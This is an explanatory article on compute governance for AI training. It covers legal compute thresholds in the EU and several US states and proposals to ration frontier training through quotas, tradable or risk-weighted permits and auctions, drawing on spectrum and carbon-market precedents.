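# Compute quotas for training large AI models: thresholds, auctions and public tenders

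## What a training compute threshold is and what a quota would add

A training quota is a right to use a stated amount of computing power to train artificial intelligence (AI) models during a stated period, out of a limited total. Quotas are a form of compute governance, the branch of AI policy that regulates the chips and computation used for AI systems, on the grounds that both are easier to measure than a finished model's abilities. A legislature would first set a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which legal duties begin. It would then let only developers that hold a quota train models above that threshold. It could sell the quotas by auction, award them by public tender on criteria such as safety and public benefit, or give them away.

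Thresholds already exist in European and American law. In the statutes described below, they trigger requirements for reports, audits and safety plans, but none of these statutes allots a limited amount of compute. Claims about how training quotas would work therefore rest on proposals, experience with thresholds, and quota systems in other industries.

### How to count training compute

A large language model is a set of numerical values, called parameters, which training gradually adjusts as the model works through text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations performed in training. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law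 journal article, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s would be the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

For a language model the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

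The six in the formula counts operations per parameter per token. Each parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when the training procedure calculates how to correct it. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only the active parameters. A model with 10^12 active parameters and 2 × 10^13 training tokens needs 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. On A100 chips at full rated speed, that would take about 640,000 chip-weeks, or about 49,000 chips for three months. Real runs need more chip-weeks because they fall short of the rated speed. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations would cost roughly $70 million, excluding staff and experiments and assuming a rental price for newer chips that they admit is optimistic.

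There is less agreement about which operations to count. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad mass of data. They leave out trial runs and later stages such as fine-tuning on narrower tasks. Heim and Koessler would also leave out fine-tuning, partly because it usually added only about 1% to the total (14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of) and partly because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. Those percentages date from 2024, and developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. Legislators chose a wider count. California includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications along with the original run, and the preamble to the EU's AI Act also mentions compute spent on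 generating synthetic training data.

Heim and Koessler think the exact method of counting training compute hardly matters for a threshold, since the compute used in the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year. The method would matter more for a quota. A developer that has paid for 10^26 FLOP and its competitors will all want to know whether the compute used to generate synthetic data counts against that amount.

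Legislators chose training compute mostly because developers can estimate it in advance and outsiders can check it. Large runs cost millions, so developers plan them in detail and can estimate the compute before training starts, whereas dangerous abilities can't be tested until there is a model to test. The companies that rent out computing capacity can also confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Under California's statute, when the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify it.

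Training compute is also linked to the risks legislators care about. More compute tends to lower a model's error rate, models with lower error rates tend to be more capable, and the misuse or failure of more capable models tends to do more harm. Each of these links is loose. Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk and would use it only to pick out the models that deserve closer scrutiny.

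### The thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold | Status in October 2026 | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force | Notice to the European Commission, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force | Transparency reports, incident reports; a published safety framework for large firms |
| New York RAISE Act | California's definition | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Transparency and incident reports; further duties for large firms |
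| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Similar reports; disclosure statement, fee and yearly audit for large firms |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Revoked in 2025 | Notice of training, security measures, results of safety tests |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's online edition of *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood in July 2026. The Commission can also place a model in this class by its own decision, whatever the compute, and can change the threshold. Under Recital 111 of the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, 10^25 is an initial threshold, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve. A much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps to decide whether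 a model is general-purpose. This threshold is only indicative and comes from Commission guidelines of July 2025, as Technology's Legal Edge reported in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

California's threshold is ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. Anyone who starts training one becomes a frontier developer. The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model and report any critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, comply with it, and send the state regular summaries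 of the risks from their internal use of the models. A violation can cost up to $1 million, but the statute does not stop any training run or require approval for one.

New York's original bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs, but the final version follows California on which models the law covers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amendment also replaced compute with revenue as the test of a "large" developer, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act* by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

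Illinois has gone furthest. The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the Senate passed in May 2026 uses the 10^26 figure, and LegiScan's log of the bill, *IL SB0315*, lists no House amendment before the House passed it by 110 votes to none. Frontier developers there have 72 hours to report a critical incident, the same as in New York, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028 large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year, which neither of the other two states requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Another clause is more relevant to quotas because it makes filing and payment conditions of training. From 1 January 2027 no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois, even in part, without a current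 disclosure statement on file and a paid fee.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, was the first working example of a compute threshold. It required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations, the security of the resulting model, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. A separate reporting requirement covered large computing clusters, with a threshold set in operations per second. President Trump revoked the order on taking office.

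Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 publicly available models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold in April 2025 and two above the 10^26 threshold. By the end of 2028, they forecast a median of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). They projected that compute for AI would grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year, assumed that 30 to 40% of it would go to training released models, and divided that share among model sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023.

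The forecast's medians are probably too low, because its database holds only notable models. Counting models worldwide has the opposite effect, because it includes models outside the Commission's remit, such as a Chinese model that never reaches the European market. The 2025 count is also eighteen months old and, given the growth that Kumar and Manning project, must now be well out of date.

With a fixed threshold, the number of new models covered grows each year. Kumar and Manning expect that a threshold that moves with the frontier would cover only about 14 to 16 models a year, those within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. An authority that rationed everything above 10^26 FLOP would soon be dividing compute among dozens of models, many of them far behind the leaders. To deal only with the leaders, it would have to raise the threshold regularly, and developers just below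 it would know that it was going to rise.

### From notification to prohibition

A threshold only marks a place. What the law does there can be mild or severe, and four degrees are worth keeping apart.

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and five developers each plan a run of 10^27 FLOP in the coming year. Under a duty of notification, all five tell the government and go ahead, using 5 × 10^27 FLOP in total. Under a licence, each developer must first meet certain conditions, perhaps on security and testing. If only four meet them, those four can train, and so could a sixth firm that met them, because the number of licences is not limited. Under a quota, the authority also sets a cap on the total compute that all quotas together allow. If the cap is 2 × 10^27 FLOP and all of a run's compute counts towards it, only two of the planned runs can go ahead, even if all five developers meet the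 conditions. Under a prohibition, nobody may train above 10^26 FLOP.

A licensing authority decides whether each applicant is safe enough, and approving one developer does not stop it from approving others. A quota system caps total training compute, so giving more to one developer leaves less for the rest, and the authority must choose between applicants who may all be acceptable. Auctions and tenders are two ways of making that choice. The cap also gives each allocation a market value, which a licence open to every qualified firm would mostly lack.

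The laws in the table are near the mild end of the range. The EU and California require more than notification, since developers must assess risks and, in the EU, reduce them, but developers still decide whether to train. The Illinois filing rule resembles a licence, but its stated conditions are a document and a payment, which any large developer can supply. A true licensing regime would have conditions that an applicant could fail, and a quota regime would also need a cap.

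### What a quota could ration

A quota on training can limit at least three things: the total compute used above the threshold, the number of runs, or the size of the largest run. Proposals are not always clear about which limit they mean, and the consequences differ considerably.

Rationing total compute is the most flexible version, because units of compute are easy to split and trade. Developers can divide a cap of 2 × 10^27 FLOP into two runs of 10^27 or ten of 2 × 10^26. But the cap sets no separate limit on the size of a single run. In the example above, one developer could buy the entire quota and train a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, twice the compute of any run the five had planned without a quota. Total training would fall, but the largest run would be bigger than it would have been without the quota. Whether that is a success depends on whether the legislature wants to limit the total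 amount of training or the capability of the most capable model.

If the quota covers the whole of any run that crosses the threshold, the developer of the 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP model from the earlier example needs permits for all 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and has a strong reason to trim the run to just under 10^26 and need none. If the quota covers only the part above the threshold, the developer needs permits for 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the number of permits required no longer jumps at the threshold. However, the first 10^26 operations of every run then stay outside the cap.

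Limiting the number of runs, such as to five a year, is simpler to announce. It suits a public tender, where officials compare whole projects. It also gives each winner a reason to make its one run as large as its chips and money allow. Such a quota depends heavily on how a run is defined, because a developer might keep adding to an existing model and deny that it had begun a new one. California counts the compute used for later modifications toward the earlier model's total. That method would show how much the model had grown, but it would not settle whether the developer needed a second slot.

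A limit on the size of the largest training run comes closest to the aim of pacing, which is to delay the arrival of AI of a given capability. It directly limits how capable the biggest model can be, as long as developers do not learn to get more capability from the same compute. It does not limit the number of models, so any number of firms could train up to the limit. If the same limit binds everyone and nobody can pay to exceed it, it is a common ceiling rather than a quota. It becomes a quota when the authority grants a few developers the right to exceed it.

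A legislature worried about one buyer taking the whole quota could combine these limits by capping the total and setting a maximum for any single run, though it would then have more rules to enforce.

All three versions leave much of the industry's computing untouched. As a rough indication of scale, Kumar and Manning assumed that 60% of AI compute in 2025 and 2026, and 70% in the two years after, would go to uses other than training released models, chiefly research experiments and inference (running finished models for users). Under a narrow definition of training, developers could continue to run experiments without a quota and use them to find better algorithms.

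### From rationing chips to rationing training

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the fullest early treatment of the proposal to steer AI through its hardware. Its 19 authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, among others. The paper argues that compute is a good target for government regulation because chips are physical, whereas data and algorithms can be copied at almost no cost. Large clusters are hard to hide, a seller can refuse a buyer, operations can be counted, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

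They said a government could use this control over compute to see what developers are doing, enforce rules against them, and change the allocation of compute to influence who builds which systems and when. Under allocation they included subsidies for defensive and safety research, wider access for poorer countries, a joint international project, and changing the overall pace of AI. They disagreed about which of these measures, if any, would be desirable. They were writing a year after the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause in the training of the most powerful systems.

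In their paper, they use "compute quota" to mean a limit on how many AI chips manufacturers may produce each year, not a quota on training. This limit would slow the growth of computing power for every purpose, and they list several drawbacks. Chip prices would rise, which would most hurt buyers who already struggle to afford compute. Chipmakers would probably lose profits and fight the rule. Investment in new factories would fall, and since a factory takes years to build, a government that changed its mind could not quickly reverse the effect. The quota also would not let the government choose who gets the chips, except to the extent that high prices drive some buyers away.

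As an alternative, they sketched a "compute reserve". One or more governments would buy most of the leading chips at market price, then sell or lease them at a rate that depended on how well safety work was keeping up. For example, the reserve might review the evidence every six months and decide to fill only half of each pending order. Chipmakers would keep their income and their incentive to build factories, but the public would bear the cost of chips losing value in storage. Officials would also gain power over a whole technical field. They noted that societies rarely give anyone such power, and left open whether doing so would ever be wise.

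A quota on training limits training runs instead of chip production. This avoids some of the objections to a limit on chips. Chip production can continue, a hospital or small firm that uses finished models needs no quota, and the authority can choose among developers, which it can't do by limiting production. But training is harder to measure. A regulator can count chips as they leave a handful of factories, but to measure training it has to know what the chips are later used for, in data centres that run many kinds of work at once, and whether two stretches of computation belong to the same model.

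## The case for capping total compute and auctioning permits

A legislature could ration training by fixing the number of permits and auctioning them. Advocates of this method borrow from cap-and-trade, which several governments use to limit carbon emissions. Under cap-and-trade, the government sets a limit on total emissions and issues permits that add up to it. Firms may trade the permits, but each must hold enough to cover its emissions.

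The cap limits total training compute however rich developers become, as long as they obey the law. Developers can then trade permits, which determines who uses the compute. Suppose each permit covers 10^26 FLOP and two developers hold ten permits each. One could earn $250 million by using an eleventh permit, while the other would lose $100 million by giving up its tenth. Both gain from a sale at any price in between, and total training compute stays the same. A large part of the appeal is that officials don't need to know either figure, since developers who want free permits have a strong incentive to exaggerate what they would do with them.

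A permit price also encourages developers to use less compute. If a permit for 10^26 FLOP cost $150 million, a figure used here only for illustration, it would cost about twice as much as the computing itself, which Heim and Koessler put at roughly $70 million. A developer that learned to train the same model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 6 × 10^26 would save about $220 million. Such savings are pure gain in climate policy, but in AI policy they have a drawback, because developers who get more from each operation can also build more capable models under the same cap.

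The highest bidder is not necessarily the safest developer, because developers bid based on what a model will earn them and leave out any harm that falls on other people.

### Permits weighted by risk

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Joel Christoph proposes that a regulator use compute thresholds and signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes. The regulator would cap the total compute for those runs in each period and issue tradable permits in units of compute. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and the potential for misuse, and their findings would set a risk multiplier that raises or lowers the number of permits a run needs. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the system, and some of the revenue from auctioning permits would pay for auditing and evaluation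 in poorer countries.

The article gives no values for the multiplier and no permit price, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose a developer plans a run of 8 × 10^26 FLOP, and one permit covers 10^26 FLOP at a multiplier of 1:

permits needed = 8 × risk multiplier

The developer needs 6 permits with a multiplier of 0.75 and 12 with a multiplier of 1.5. At $150 million each, the permits cost $900 million or $1.8 billion. Lowering the multiplier from 1.5 to 0.75 would therefore save the developer $900 million, a reward that few safety rules match. The developer would gain by spending up to that amount on security and testing, provided that the spending led the evaluators to lower the multiplier.

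By the same calculation, changing the evaluators' multiplier by 0.1 would change the bill for this run by $120 million, so developers would hire lawyers and lobbyists to influence the evaluators' judgement. Christoph compares the multiplier to the risk weights in banking rules, which require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets, and he concedes that those weights involve trade-offs between measurement, gaming and enforcement.

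Risk weighting also loosens the cap. If the authority issues 60 permits and every developer has a multiplier of 1.5, developers can train with 4 × 10^27 FLOP in total. If every developer earns 0.75, the same 60 permits cover 8 × 10^27 FLOP. A legislature that cares about risk per operation may accept this increase, but it would work against a legislature that wants to slow the growth of capability, because either good safety scores or lenient scoring would double the amount of training.

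Timing is also a problem, because a developer needs its permits before there is a model to test. Evaluators would have to either judge the developer's security, plans and earlier models, or set a provisional multiplier and then demand more permits or refund some after testing. With a provisional multiplier, a developer could finish a run, receive a bad score and have to buy six more permits when none are for sale.

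Finally, a lower permit price weakens the incentive. At $5 million a permit, the developer in the example would save $30 million by improving its score, and might not bother.

### Permits for building chips and robots

The most ambitious permit scheme appears in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in July 2026. It describes Plan A, an imagined agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. The paper presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

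In the AI 2040 scenario, AI and robots make the economy grow so fast that the countries in the agreement cap the production of both chips and robots. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage that limits production growth to fourfold a year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100s, an Nvidia AI chip. Permits become the scarcest input, at around $200,000 for each robot. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* says that governments auction the permits and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, describe the system as "compute cap-and-trade" that holds growth to one doubling a year.

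These permits ration hardware. Plan A limits training separately, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), through a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise together, at the same rate. Nobody can pay to exceed it. So the best-known plan with compute permits limits training through a common ceiling, whereas a training quota would sell permits for it.

The LessWrong reviewer expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. The reviewer thinks a per-capita limit would shrink China's lead, while the United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already has. Any international cap on training would raise the same dispute, because governments would have to agree on the number of permits and who collects the money before an auction could divide the permits among firms. The reviewer also considers a permit price of $200,000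 too low under the plan's own assumptions. Even at that price, the permits would be worth $16 trillion if all 80 million robots needed one.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that Plan A pauses software progress while letting hardware accumulate. Under the plan, total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster. On that estimate, if the agreement collapsed in 2033, the explosion would run 5 × 5 = 25 times faster than without the plan. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would run about 600 times faster. Kokotajlo replies, in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, that if the deal breaks down, the parties should destroy the data centres they built after making it.

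A training quota that did not limit chip production would have a milder form of this weakness. Developers could keep buying chips for other work, then switch them all to training on the day a new government repealed the cap. No domestic legislature is likely to pass a quota law that requires data centres to be destroyed.

Kokotajlo also suggests a more modest law, without permits, that could require each company to use, say, 80% of its compute to serve customers and no more than 20% for research and development. This would restrain research that a narrow training quota doesn't cover. But it would limit only the share of compute used for research, so a company that doubled its chips could double its research compute.

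### A cap on running models instead of training them

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, would leave training alone and cap inference. They want to cut energy use and help smaller firms compete, and they propose to give permits away free. Each company *i* would receive a yearly allowance:

A_i = O_i × B × C_i

O_i is the company's output, measured in operations. B is the benchmark for energy use per operation, and C_i is an assistance factor, normally 1, which the authority can raise to reward clean energy or lower to punish past violations. If the company actually uses E_i energy per operation, its allowance, A_i, covers A_i / E_i operations.

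A company that performs 10^27 operations a year, with a benchmark of 10^-12 joules per operation and an assistance factor of 1, receives an allowance of 10^15 joules, or about 280 gigawatt-hours. If its chips and software need 0.8 × 10^-12 joules per operation, it uses four fifths of the allowance and can sell the rest. A competitor of the same size that needs 1.25 × 10^-12 joules per operation must buy an additional amount equal to a quarter of its allowance.

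This formula sets an efficiency standard and lets companies trade allowances, but despite its name, it doesn't fix the total. A company's allowance depends on its own output, not other companies', so if all of them doubled their output, the authority would issue twice as many allowances. To cap the total, the authority would have to scale down every allowance whenever the sum exceeded a fixed limit.

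Bornstein and Bedi also offer a proof that cap-and-trade reduces computing. They suppose that a company performs *x* operations, that its model's error falls with computing as x^-k, and that each operation costs *a* to run. The company then chooses *x* to make −x^-k − ax as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

x* = (k / a)^(1/(k+1))

Now let the company buy or sell permits at a price *b* per operation. Any operation it performs uses up a permit that it could have sold, so the true cost of an operation rises from *a* to *a + b*, and the best choice becomes:

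x* = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

Any permit price above zero reduces the number of operations. With k = 1, for example, a price of three times the running cost would halve it.

The mathematics is right, but it takes as given the permit price *b*, which a regulator would most like to know. In a real market, the price would depend on the cap. If the authority issued more permits than companies wanted, the price would fall to zero and computing wouldn't fall at all. The company's own allowance doesn't appear in the formula for x*. A company with many free permits is richer than one that has to buy them, but both face the same cost for one more operation, so both choose the same amount of computing.

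They exempt training because they think a cap on all development would be harsh, unrealistic and bad for research. Inference, they add, earns most of the money and accounts for an outsized share of emissions. They estimate that OpenAI alone uses around 10^27 operations a year to answer queries, about as much as they expect it to take to train a single state-of-the-art model. Capping only inference is sensible for their purposes, but it does little for a legislature worried about dangerous capabilities, which mostly arise in training.

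### Selling permits or giving them away

If a permit sells for $150 million, a developer that uses one gives up $150 million even if it received the permit for free, because it could have sold it. So in theory, free allocation and an auction lead to the same training runs, provided that permits are easy to trade. The two methods differ in who gets the money, how newcomers fare, and what firms do to qualify.

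The simplest way to allocate permits for free is grandfathering, which gives each firm permits for a fraction of its past use. This would give most training permits to the developers that had trained the most, and a new firm would have to buy permits from companies it hoped to compete with. Developers who expected the law would also have an incentive to train more during the period used to measure past use, which would increase the activity the legislature wanted to slow.

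Bornstein and Bedi prefer benchmarking, which ties permits to output. A steelworks, for example, receives permits for each ton of steel it makes, at the rate an efficient plant would need. An equivalent unit of output is hard to define for AI training. Allocating permits by the number of operations would reward firms for using more compute, while allocating them by capability would subsidise the capability that the authority meant to restrain.

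The best argument for free permits is the risk of leakage, the movement of a regulated activity to places where the rule doesn't apply. Bornstein and Bedi fear that AI companies would relocate to avoid paying for permits. But if a developer could sell its free permits and train abroad, they would give it another reason to leave. To prevent this, the authority would have to cancel the permits of anyone who moved, which would make them less tradable. Bornstein and Bedi list the EU among the systems that distribute allowances free, but it has auctioned more than half of its allowances since 2013. Most power stations, which can't easily move, have had to buy all of theirs, while industries with strong foreign competitors still receive many free.

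AI training can move more easily than a power station, though it still needs many chips and a lot of electricity in one place. The strength of the case for auctioning permits therefore depends on whether the law can cover developers who train abroad. If it can, the case is strong, because the public collects the value of a right it created and no official has to decide which developers deserve permits for their past training.

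### How to sell 30 permits

In a uniform-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed list of how many permits it would buy at each price. The authority accepts the highest bids until it runs out of permits, and every winner pays the same price, usually the lowest accepted bid or the highest rejected one. The method is quick, and governments often use it for bonds and carbon permits, but a large buyer can lower the price by asking for less. Suppose a developer wants 12 permits and the price would be $150 million each, so it would pay $1.8 billion. If it asks for only 10 and the price falls to $120 million, it pays $1.2 billion. It gains by asking for fewer if the last two permits are worth less than $600 million to it.

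In an ascending auction, the authority announces a price and raises it step by step, while bidders reduce their demands until they no longer exceed the number of permits on offer. Bidders learn from each other's bids, which helps when nobody is sure what a permit is worth, as would be the case at the first sale. They can also use their bids to signal to each other.

Both methods work best when 10 permits are worth about half as much to a buyer as 20. This is often untrue for a developer, which plans a training run around a particular model, cluster of chips and release date. With half the compute it could train a smaller model, but that model might be no better than those already on sale, and so worth almost nothing. A developer that needs 20 permits and bids for them one at a time risks paying for 10 and being unable to use them. This risk, which economists call the exposure problem, leads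 cautious bidders to bid low or stay away.

A package auction, also called a combinatorial auction, lets firms bid for a set of items that they win in full or not at all. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025) describes a plan to use such auctions for renting computing time, because some customers need an uninterrupted stretch and others can split their work. The firms behind that market have a commercial interest in the idea, but the difficulty of meeting these different needs is real, and it would be more serious for training permits.

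Suppose the authority has 30 permits of 10^26 FLOP each. Developer A needs 20 or none, and 20 are worth $3.4 billion to it. B, C and D need 10 each, which are worth $2.5 billion to B, $1.8 billion to C and $1.5 billion to D. Per permit, the values are $250 million for B, $180 million for C, $170 million for A and $150 million for D.

If the authority sells to the bidders with the highest value per permit, B and C get 10 permits each, and the last 10 go to A, which can't use them. The sale produces $4.3 billion in value, $2.5 billion from B and $1.8 billion from C. At a uniform price of $170 million per permit, A pays $1.7 billion for its 10. Reselling them to D would raise the total value to $5.8 billion, but D would pay at most $1.5 billion, so A would still lose at least $200 million. A developer that foresaw this loss might not bid at all.

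In a package auction, the authority instead compares the combinations that fit within 30 permits:

| Winners | Permits used | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | 20 | $4.3 billion |
| A and D | 30 | $4.9 billion |
| A and C | 30 | $5.2 billion |
| B, C and D | 30 | $5.8 billion |
| A and B | 30 | $5.9 billion |

A and B win. The authority can set their payments using a rule named after the economist William Vickrey, under which each winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because it took part.

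Without A, the best combination would be B, C and D, worth $5.8 billion. With A in the auction, the others get only B's $2.5 billion, so A pays the difference, $3.3 billion. Without B, the best combination would be A and C, worth $5.2 billion. With B, the others get A's $3.4 billion, so B pays $1.8 billion. The authority collects $5.1 billion, an average of $170 million a permit.

A's bid helps decide whether A wins but doesn't change what A pays, and the same is true for B. A bidder acting alone therefore does best by bidding what the permits are worth to it. The drawback is complexity. A minister would have to explain to B why it pays $180 million a permit when A pays $165 million. The calculation is easy with five bidders but becomes difficult with dozens of bidders and many possible packages.

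### What spectrum and carbon markets suggest

Governments have sold scarce rights to a few large technology companies before. In March and April 2000 the British government auctioned five licences to use radio spectrum for third-generation (3G) mobile phones. Ken Binmore and Paul Klemperer, the economists who led the design, describe the sale in *The Biggest Auction Ever* (2002). Britain had four mobile operators at the time, and the government reserved the largest licence for a newcomer and allowed no firm more than one. Thirteen firms entered the ascending auction. Over 150 rounds, the total of the bids rose from £500 million to about £22.5 billion.

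Other countries copied the format but raised much less. The Netherlands also offered five licences later that year, but it already had five operators. Most potential newcomers partnered with an existing operator instead of bidding on their own, and the sale raised about €170 per inhabitant, compared with about €650 in Britain. In Switzerland, four bidders remained for four licences, and the government received about €20 per inhabitant. Falling telecom share prices that year explain some of the gap, but Klemperer attributes much of it to the lack of competition.

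An auction of frontier training permits, with perhaps five serious bidders, could turn out like the Dutch and Swiss 3G auctions. If the authority offered five equal permits to five developers, each could get one without competing, and the price would stay near the minimum. The authority would need to offer clearly less than the bidders want in total, which a real cap does by definition. It could also reserve some permits for newcomers, but these might go unsold. A newcomer to 3G could borrow money to hire engineers and build masts, while a newcomer to frontier training would also need chips and researchers that its competitors are trying to get.

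The British design also avoided some difficulties that would arise in an auction of compute permits. Each firm could win only one licence, so no bidder could lower the price by asking for fewer, and none needed to win a combination of licences. The licences ran for about 20 years, so the firms would not be bidding against each other again the next year.

The EU carbon market is the precedent that Christoph relies on. It opened in 2005, and the authorities gave out too many permits. The first verified figures, published in April 2006, showed that firms had received about 4% more permits for 2005 than they needed. The price, which had reached about €30 a ton, halved within days. By the end of 2007 it was close to zero, because firms couldn't carry permits from the first trading period into the next. A second surplus followed the financial crisis. By 2013 it stood at around 2 billion permits,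 and the price was below €5. The EU then postponed auctions, tightened the yearly cap, and from 2019 moved surplus permits into a reserve. The price passed €100 in early 2023.

Christoph credits the scheme with recovering from its early failures and notes that the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47%. Subsidies for wind and solar power, the shift from coal to gas, and two recessions also cut emissions, so that figure doesn't isolate the effect of the cap. The episode does show that a permit market can survive a very bad start if legislators are willing to keep changing it for some 15 years, though a legislature that wants to pace AI may not have that long.

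A compute cap would also risk becoming too tight, whereas the EU's stayed too loose because it issued too many permits and then demand fell. Demand for training compute has been rising fast. If it grew fourfold a year, as the largest runs have, a 4% surplus would disappear in less than two weeks. A loose cap would soon bind, and one that seemed reasonable when the legislature voted on it might be severe by the first auction. The permit price could rise several times over in a year, which would make it hard for developers to plan and put the authority under intense pressure to issue more permits.

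Five developers would also be too few to make much of a market. Thousands of factories and power stations trade carbon permits, so a firm that needs more can find a seller at a known price. A developer that needs more training permits would have to buy them from one of four competitors, each of which might rather leave its permits unused than sell them. The advocates' argument that trade moves permits to whoever values them most is therefore much weaker here than in the carbon market, and it matters more to get the first allocation right.

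### Reserve prices, periods, banking and collusion

With so few bidders, the authority would need a reserve price, a minimum below which it doesn't sell. Suppose C and D drop out of the auction above. A and B together want exactly 30 permits, so neither takes anything from another bidder, and under Vickrey's rule both pay nothing. A reserve price of $100 million a permit would bring in $3 billion and still leave both better off than without permits. A reserve price that is too high would leave permits unsold. With all four bidding and a reserve price of $175 million, A would have to pay $3.5 billion for permits worth $3.4 billion to it and would withdraw, as would D. Only B and C would buy, and 10 permits would remain. A spectrum authority would consider unsold licences a waste, but an authority that wants less training may not mind unsold permits.

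The length of the quota period involves a similar trade-off. Developers order chips and plan data centres years ahead, and a run may take several months, so they would want quotas that last for years. But if algorithms improve quickly, a quota sold for five years could allow far more capable models in its last year than in its first, and the authority would have given up its power to tighten it. The authority could instead sell part of each year's permits three years ahead, part one year ahead and the rest at the start of the year. For runs that span two years, the simplest rule is to count operations towards the year in which the developer performs them, though a developer could then begin a run without knowing whether it could afford the permits to finish.

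Banking, the right to save unused permits for later, softens such problems. It also puts a floor under the price, since a permit that is useful next year is worth something today. The first EU period shows what can happen without banking. Bornstein and Bedi include it in their scheme for inference, where it does little harm, but in training it could defeat the purpose. A developer that bought 10 permits a year and saved them for three years could perform one run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, three times what a single year's permits would allow. An operation saved for three years would also yield more capability than one used today, because the algorithms would be better, whereas a ton of carbon does about the same damage whenever it is emitted. An authority could let each saved permit lose, say, half its value every year, or limit the size of any single run.

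Collusion is the hardest of these problems, since the bidders would be few, know each other well, and meet every year. Germany's 1999 sale of mobile spectrum, described in Klemperer's *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (2002), shows how little communication collusion requires. The government offered ten blocks, and any new bid had to be at least 10% above the last. Mannesmann opened at 18.18 million marks per megahertz on five blocks and 20 million on the other five. Because 18.18 plus 10% is almost exactly 20, its rival T-Mobile took this as an offer to split the blocks. T-Mobile bid 20 million on the cheaper five, Mannesmann did not respond, and the auction ended after two rounds.

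Sealed bids would prevent that kind of signal, but they don't prevent private agreements, and Vickrey payments are unusually vulnerable to them. In the example with 30 permits, C and D lose if everyone bids honestly. Suppose they agree to bid $3.4 billion each for packages worth $1.8 billion to C and $1.5 billion to D. B, C and D now win with bids totaling $9.3 billion. Without C, the best combination would be A and D, at $6.8 billion. The other winners, B and D, bid a total of $5.9 billion, so C pays the difference of $900 million. By the same calculation, D pays $900 million and B pays nothing. The authority collects $1.8 billion instead of the $5.1 billion it would collect if everyone bid honestly. C and D need to trust each other, because either would have lost $100 million by overbidding alone.

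The permits in this case still produce $5.8 billion of value, only $100 million short of the best result. The conspiracy mainly reduces revenue, and the price no longer shows how much bidders value the permits. An authority could guard against this with a reserve price, limits on how much any firm may buy, secrecy about who is bidding, and prosecution under competition law. It would also have to watch for a bidder that buys permits just to keep them from a rival.

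## The case for awarding quotas by public tender

In the auction of 30 permits described above, developers A and B win because they value the permits most. Nobody asks how well either would protect its model from theft, or whether either would halt a run after a bad test result. A careless developer may have an advantage, since it can bid the money it doesn't spend on safety.

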